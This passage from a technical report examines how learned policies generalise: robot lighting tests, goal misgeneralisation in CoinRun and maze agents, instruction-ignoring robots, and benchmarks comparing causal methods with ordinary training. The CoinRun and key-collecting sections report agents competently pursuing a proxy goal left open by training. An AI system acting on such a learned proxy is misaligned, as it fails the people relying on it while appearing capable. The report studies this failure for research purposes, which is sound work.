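| Brightness of wrist image (0–255) | 163.3 | 161.6 | 130.4 |
| Colour saturation of front image | 0.110 | 0.162 | 0.103 |
| Successful attempts | | 20 of 40 | 19 of 40 |

The light in the room fell by a factor of 11.5, but the front camera's image became only 3% darker and the wrist camera's 19% darker. Both cameras adjusted their exposure automatically, which most likely compensated for the rest of the drop in light. Cowling did not repeat the test with exposure locked, so the evidence for this explanation is indirect.

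The policies therefore did not have to cope with dark images, so the result does not show that they could. The study is also small, and the 95% confidence interval for the change in success runs from a fall of 23 percentage points to a rise of 19. One block of ten attempts was accidentally run twice. It gave seven successes both times, but the outcomes agreed for only six of the ten ball positions, about as many as expected by chance.

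The images differed from those in training even when the room matched the training conditions. In normal light, colours in the front image were 47% more saturated than in training, although the light level was about the same. The low-light images were closer in colour to the training images. Anyone testing how a policy responds to lighting should therefore check the images as well as the room.

Automatic exposure may explain some of the disagreement about lighting. A simulator can darken the image directly, while a real camera may correct for a dark room before the image reaches the policy. In LIBERO-Plus, lighting changes lowered the original OpenVLA's success rate from 76.5% to 4.4%, whereas new lighting lowered the real robot's success rate in the 2023 study by only about eight points. The models also differ, so automatic exposure is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

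### CoinRun and the goal that training left open

A fixed factor can also hide which goal an agent has learned, as the lemma on ambiguous training goals showed. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in reinforcement learning.

Their best-known example uses CoinRun, one of the Procgen games. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the generator varied the layout from level to level but always put the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

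When the team moved the coin, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. They still avoided enemies and crossed obstacles in levels they had not seen before. Training on varied layouts had taught them to get through new levels, but not to seek the coin rather than the right-hand end.

This differs from the robots that reached for an object's old position. Langosco and colleagues distinguish such competent pursuit of the wrong goal from a failure of capability, where the agent no longer does anything sensible. In their formal definition, a policy shows goal misgeneralisation if it earns little reward in the new environment and, on average over its trajectories τ,

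Σ_R p(τ | R) × η(R) > Σ_d p(τ | d) × η(d).

The left side is the probability of the behaviour if the agent pursues some reward function R. The right side is the probability of the behaviour if the agent follows some policy d that optimises nothing. The weights η express how plausible each reward function or policy was beforehand. The behaviour must therefore fit the pursuit of some goal better than it fits an arbitrary fixed routine.

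Several goals may fit the same behaviour. For example, the CoinRun agents might have been heading for the wall beside the coin rather than just moving right. The team's further experiments favoured "move right". The agents did not ignore the coin completely, since they missed it somewhat less often than an agent that could not see it would have.

### How a few exceptions can change the goal

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and placing it at random in more levels reduced it further. The 2% had this effect even though it barely changes the average reward. An agent that always runs to the end loses at most 10 points in each of those levels, or 0.2 points per level averaged over all training levels. Without such levels, the agent loses no reward by always running to the end, so training doesn't correct this behaviour.

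The exceptions need to separate the two goals clearly. In a second game, the agent had to find cheese in a maze, and the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When the team moved the cheese in tests, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around that corner. Results improved as the region grew, but the agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. When the region is small, going to the corner still brings the agent close to the cheese.

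Another maze experiment separated colour from shape. In training, the goal was always a yellow diagonal line, in a random place. In the test, the agent could go to a yellow gem or a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time in a sample of 102, leaving out cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem. Because the goal's position varied in training, going to a fixed place would not have worked, but looking for either yellow things or diagonal lines would have. The preference for colour must therefore have come from the learning algorithm or the network.

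An agent can also learn to pursue a step towards the intended goal instead of the goal itself. In one game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest required a key. The ratio of keys to chests was fixed in training, with twice as many chests as keys, so another key was always worth collecting. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

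### Robots that do not follow the instruction

The LIBERO robots show a similar problem with written instructions. When Fei and colleagues removed the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT performed almost as well as before on one group of tasks. The scene alone must have been enough to identify the task, so following the instruction and doing what was usual in that scene would both have earned a perfect score in training.

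The team named a different object in the same scene to separate these two rules. Success on the new task fell almost to zero. In one case, the instruction asked for butter, but the robot put the alphabet soup in the basket, as it had in training. That looks like the CoinRun failure, since the robot performed the wrong task competently. But the robots that closed their grippers on empty space in LIBERO-PRO seem to have learned a sequence of movements, without a goal that could adapt to a new position.

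A model can perform well after an instruction is reworded because it ignores the instruction. In Colosseum V2, a paraphrase lowered ACT's success by less than one percentage point, and Morgan and colleagues suspect that ACT ignores the text. For π0.5 with two arms, a paraphrase reduced success by 63.6%, so this model did use the instruction but depended too much on its exact wording. An instruction from another task reduced success by 87.8%, but this larger drop is not necessarily a fault, because a robot that follows a different instruction should no longer complete the original task.

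If designers recorded several tasks in the same scene, training would favour following the instruction over repeating the usual action. As with the coin, they would first have to notice that the scene and the task had always appeared together, because adding more lighting conditions, backgrounds and camera angles would not separate the two.

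## Whether causal methods outperform ordinary training on varied data

Recording several tasks in each scene takes work, and designers must first know which factors to separate. Causal methods might generalise better from data that designers already have. Some keep only invariant relations, some learn the factors separately, and others learn a causal graph. A fair test is to train a causal method and an ordinary one on the same varied data, then compare them in a new environment. The longest-running series of such tests comes from image classification rather than work on agents.

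### DomainBed

In image classification, researchers call an environment a "domain" and good prediction in a new one "domain generalisation". By 2020 they had proposed many methods for this, but tested them with different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test, DomainBed, with seven datasets and nine algorithms.

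PACS, a standard dataset, has pictures of seven kinds of object in four styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. Researchers train a classifier on three styles, measure its accuracy on the fourth, and repeat this with each style held out in turn. The score is the average of the four accuracies.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that carefully implemented ordinary training performed as well as the best specialised methods. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) quotes their conclusion that no algorithm in DomainBed beat ordinary training by more than 1%.

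They also argued that a method is incomplete without a procedure for choosing its settings, such as the strength of an invariance penalty. This procedure can matter a lot in the thermometer example. If the designers train in the buildings with t = 1 and t = 4, they have to choose between no penalty, which gives the rule from ordinary training, and a strong penalty, which gives the heater-only rule.

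If designers compare the ordinary rule and the heater-only rule on fresh data from the training buildings, the average errors are 0.71 and 1, so they choose no penalty and the invariance method becomes ordinary training. If they use data from a test building with t = 100, the errors are 8.67 and 1, so they choose the strong penalty. But they would not normally have data from the test building before deployment. They could instead hold back one whole training domain to make the choice, but this leaves less variation to train on.

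Papers still differ in the data they use to choose settings. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) uses data from the training domains, while *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) uses data distributed like the test domain, so their scores are not directly comparable.

### Re-evaluations up to 2026

*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives accuracies (%) on PACS for ordinary training and several other methods. The last column shows each method's lowest accuracy on any single style.

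| Method | Average | Hardest style |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83.8 | 76.0 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 81.1 | 71.1 |
| CORAL | 83.5 | 76.6 |
| Fishr | 85.5 | 78.4 |
| DynMoE | 85.2 | 71.7 |
| SAGM | 86.4 | 80.7 |
| GMoE | 87.3 | 76.7 |

The results for invariance methods are mixed. Invariant risk minimisation did worse than ordinary training. CORAL, which makes the features' statistics similar across domains, did about as well as ordinary training, and Fishr, which does something similar with training gradients, did 1.7 points better. The two highest averages came from SAGM and GMoE, neither of which is designed to find causes. SAGM favours solutions that still work when the network's weights change slightly, and GMoE divides the network into specialised parts.

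*High-Rate Mixout* (2025) reports that a simpler approach, combining many trained models by averaging either their predictions or their weights, also outperforms ordinary training and generally outperforms the specialised methods. The drawback is the computation needed to train the models, since the comparison combined 18 of them.

The comparison also depends on the quality of the baseline. According to *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, a 2025 evaluation found that ERM++, a better-tuned version of ordinary training, outperformed all recent methods on DomainBed. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) found that most methods performed about as well as ordinary training on WILDS, another benchmark. Its own method, which uses causal relations to guide the network's design, improved on the baseline in almost all the datasets.

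A more recent causal method gained more, but under restricted conditions. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports average gains of about 2 to 4 percentage points on three DomainBed datasets. The pretrained network that turns images into features was frozen in these tests, so differences between methods came from the training objective. When the whole network was trained, the advantage disappeared in the one case reported, PACS with photographs held out. The causal method scored 95.0%, ordinary training 95.1% and invariant risk minimisation 95.2%. However, photographs leave little room for improvement. With the frozen network, ordinary training scored 93.2% on photographs but only 37.6% on sketches, so holding out sketches would better test whether the advantage survives full training.

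### Too few domains, and averages that hide the worst case

Advocates of causal methods can reply that these benchmarks do not meet the theory's conditions. PACS provides only three training domains at a time, while the theorem on invariant risk minimisation can require more than 100. A poor result on PACS therefore does not contradict the theorem.

Designers with three domains still need to choose a method, and the theorem is no reason to prefer this one. Rosenfeld and colleagues pointed out that ordinary training may do just as well when there are a great many domains. Invariance methods should help most between these extremes, when there are enough domains to reveal which features are misleading but too few to cover the changes the system will encounter.

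Another reply is that average accuracy hides the failures that causal methods should prevent. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes a causal method that was competitive with others on average accuracy and better than all its baselines in the worst domain. The method also did better when the researchers chose its settings by testing whether its features had the expected independence, rather than by validation accuracy. Choosing settings this way addresses the problem in the thermometer example, where validation in the training buildings favours the unstable rule.

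*DGSAM* (2025) reports the spread of accuracy across test domains as well as the usual average. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, proposes examining the full distribution of a predictor's errors across domains. Designers could then estimate, for example, the level that the error stays below in 90% of domains. Four picture styles are too few domains to estimate that level well.

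The PACS results support the complaint about averages. DynMoE, another network with specialised parts, beat ordinary training by 1.4 points on average but did 4.3 points worse on its hardest style. But invariant risk minimisation did worse than ordinary training on both measures, so judging it by the worst case would not change the conclusion here.

*Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) argues that existing methods waste the most informative data. These methods treat interventional data as just another domain, although an intervention reveals which variables should become independent.

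In their example, two binary variables, A and B, determine the position of a point on a plane, and a network has to work out both from the position. A causes B, and B normally has the same value as A. B is easier to work out, so the network can use it as a shortcut to A. The training set had 39,600 normal examples and 400 from an intervention that set B at random.

Ordinary training predicted A correctly in 99.97% of normal cases but only 58.56% of cases after the intervention. Always guessing the more common value of A would score about 60%. When Sreekumar and Boddeti gave the 400 interventional examples as much weight as all the others, accuracy after the intervention rose to 68.65%, while accuracy in normal cases fell to 93.24%. This reweighting is still ordinary training, so part of the problem was that interventional examples were rare in the training data.

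Their own method also requires the features for A and B to be independent in the interventional examples. They report that it outperforms ordinary training on artificial data, text and photographs of faces. But to use it, designers need to know which examples came from an intervention and which variable causes which.

### Agents tested on factors that varied in training

Agents can produce interventional data by acting, so causal methods might help them more than they help image classifiers. In two sets of experiments, the factors that changed at test time had already varied during training.

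Zhang and colleagues, who adapted invariance methods to block Markov decision processes, used two training environments in each of three tests with neural networks:

- In a simulated running task, they trained a model to predict what would happen next, with two background colours, and tested it with two others.
- In the same task, they trained a policy to imitate an expert from two camera angles, and tested it from a third.
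- In a task where a cart has to swing a pole upright, they gave the agent extra inputs equal to the true state multiplied by 1 in one environment and 2 in the other. The multiplier in the test was 3. The true inputs contained some noise and the extra ones did not, which tempted the agent to rely on the extra inputs.

The main baseline was ordinary training on the pooled data from both environments. The causal method did better in all three tests, but Zhang and colleagues show the results only in graphs, so the exact gains are hard to state. For the pole, they measured the generalisation gap, which can be small even for an agent that performs badly. With new camera angles, both methods' errors rose as training continued, though the causal method's rose more slowly.

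Two environments are also very few for ordinary training, so the tests do not show whether the causal methods would keep their advantage with 50 background colours, which a simulator could easily supply.

In *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2023) instead changed a correlation in the full test of CMID, the method for separating correlated features. Each simulated robot had two possible bodies, A and B, that required different control. In training, body A was blue 95% of the time and green otherwise, and body B was the reverse. The bodies and colours both varied, but the correlation between them stayed fixed.

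The agents learned from images. The baseline was SVEA, a learning algorithm that already alters its training images to make agents more robust. CMID added its penalty to SVEA. TED, the group's earlier method, assumes that features are independent. The table gives average returns, out of a possible 1,000, after the correlation reversed.

| Task | SVEA | SVEA with TED | SVEA with CMID |
|---|---|---|---|
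| Swing up a pole | 233 | 577 | 746 |
| Walk | 461 | 543 | 794 |
| Spin an object with a finger | 634 | 755 | 940 |
| Stand on one leg | 686 | 624 | 826 |

CMID raised the return by an average of 77% across these four tests and four others in which colour and body became unrelated. Much of this increase came from the pole task, where CMID more than tripled the return when the correlation reversed. On the standing task, SVEA's results varied so much between runs that the difference is uncertain. CMID also reached higher returns before the correlation changed, so some of the gain came from learning the task better.

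Another test on the pole task used 216 colours the agent had never seen. This is a larger change from training than reversing the correlation, because training included only two colours. The average return was 692 with CMID and 220 without it.

Designers who suspected that colour was a problem could paint the bodies at random, which would remove the correlation without a causal method. CMID doesn't require them to suspect a problem, but it relies on the 5% of episodes in which colour doesn't follow the usual pattern. When these fell to 1%, its performance dropped, although it still did much better than SVEA.

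### Agents tested on factors fixed in training

In *DSAP*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated robot arm after changing aspects of its task that appear to have been fixed in training. The agent's input includes a goal, such as where a block should end up. DSAP learns a causal graph of how each part of the state depends on the previous state and the agent's action, then uses the graph to filter the information that the policy receives.

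The next table gives success rates (%). SAC is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and the middle column gives the best result among the other causal methods.

| Change in the test | SAC | Best other causal method | DSAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a ball instead of a cube | 23.8 | 90.1 | 94.6 |
| Wipe a table with higher friction | 21.5 | 81.6 | 96.9 |
| Stack blocks of new shapes and colours, with an extra block in the way | 25.7 | 86.9 | 89.9 |

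The gap of about 70 points between DSAP and SAC is not a good measure of generalisation. Wang and colleagues say that SAC struggled in all these environments because rewards were rare, so it may never have learned the original tasks. DSAP's lead over the best other causal method is clear only for wiping. In the other two tests, the lead was 4.5 and 3.0 points, with spreads of about 7 to 11 points around each result.

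The learned graph seems to matter. Without the filtering, DSAP's success rates fell by 25 to 32 points, and with a deliberately wrong graph they fell by 9 to 21 points. However, the robustness theorem covers changes in variables that do not influence the reward, and friction influences how well the robot can wipe. The theorem therefore doesn't explain DSAP's largest lead over the other causal methods.

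Panayiotou and Simsek (2024), in *Curricula for Learning Robust Policies with Factored State Representations in Changing Environments*, used a simpler task in which an agent crosses a frozen lake, represented as a grid with holes in the ice. The size of the grid and the positions of the holes, the start and the goal can change between episodes. They trained two agents with the same standard algorithm, giving one the whole grid as input and the other only the distances to the goal from its immediate surroundings.

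The agent given distances learned to handle changes to all four factors even when only the holes, or only the goal, had varied in training. When trained on a single fixed layout, it solved about 25% of new layouts. The agent that saw the whole grid often failed to reach the goal even when all four factors varied throughout training.

The distances already take the holes and the goal into account, so the agent only has to move to the neighbouring square with the smallest distance. Moving the goal changes the distances but not this rule, so the result doesn't necessarily show that varying one factor can prepare an agent for changes in three others. Even with such a simple rule available, the agent trained with only the holes varied made 6.8 times as many moves as the best possible agent and fell into a hole about five times in every 900 steps.

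In a case study by da Costa Cunha and colleagues, the fixed factor was a shortcut. They gave the CartPole task eight extra inputs, which revealed the best action in every training environment but became random noise in the test. The baseline agent received these inputs and the four real measurements, while the "causal" agent received only the real measurements.

| Version of the task | Baseline, training | Baseline, test | Causal, training | Causal, test |
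|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pole | 416 | 15 | 500 | 500 |
| Pole twice as long | 460 | 23 | 487 | 487 |
| Pole three times as heavy | 490 | 14 | 346 | 347 |

The test shows how badly an agent can fail when it relies on a shortcut. Removing the shortcut also had a drawback, since the causal agent did much worse in training with the heavy pole. The researchers knew which inputs were causal and removed the others by hand, so the algorithm did not discover the causal inputs itself.

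### Whether the comparisons are fair

A causal method can win because it finds the right variables, or because someone supplies them. The next table separates these cases.

| Experiments | Causal variables supplied | Environment labels needed | Same inputs for the ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, neural networks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dunion and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
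| Wang and colleagues, DSAP | Partly: the state is already divided into variables | No | Yes |
| Panayiotou and Simsek | Yes | No | No |
| da Costa Cunha and colleagues, shortcut study | Yes | No | No |

The results with supplied variables show that good inputs help, which neither side disputes, but not that a causal method can find those inputs. DSAP is a mixed case. It learns the links between variables but does not have to extract the variables from images, which Wang and colleagues call its key limitation.

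Dunion and colleagues provide the best evidence that a method can gain without such help. In their tests, a version that received the true factors during training did worse than CMID, apparently because it was more complicated to train.

Other experiments in the survey by da Costa Cunha and colleagues also give the causal and ordinary agents different information. In one, the causal policy averaged a reward of 0.71 and the ordinary policy 0.43, but only the causal policy received a measurement related to the hidden factor. In the experiments on hidden confounders, only the causal agent could use the history of the episode. An ordinary recurrent policy would have been a fairer baseline, since it can also learn to infer a hidden factor from history. A study of visual changes reports results for the causal method before and after further training, but none for an ordinary method.

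Critics can also object that researchers designed many of these tests around the weakness their method addresses. Dunion and colleagues, for example, created a strong correlation with colour and then reversed it. They acknowledge that other distractions, such as moving backgrounds and changing camera angles, still need testing.

Advocates of causal methods can answer that a test of protection against misleading correlations has to include a misleading correlation. If a feature remains useful in the new domain, as many do across photographs and drawings, a method that discards it can only lose accuracy. Purpose-built tests measure how much a causal method helps when a correlation breaks, while benchmarks such as DomainBed come closer to measuring its net benefit when nobody has deliberately broken one.

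Designers with a simulator also need to know whether a causal method works better than training an ordinary agent while varying the factor that might change. Among these experiments on agents, only Panayiotou and Simsek trained the ordinary agent on the full range of variation used in the test, and they gave it different inputs from the causal agent. For the wiping task, Wang and colleagues list no baseline trained on tables with varied friction, so domain randomisation might do at least as well as DSAP there.
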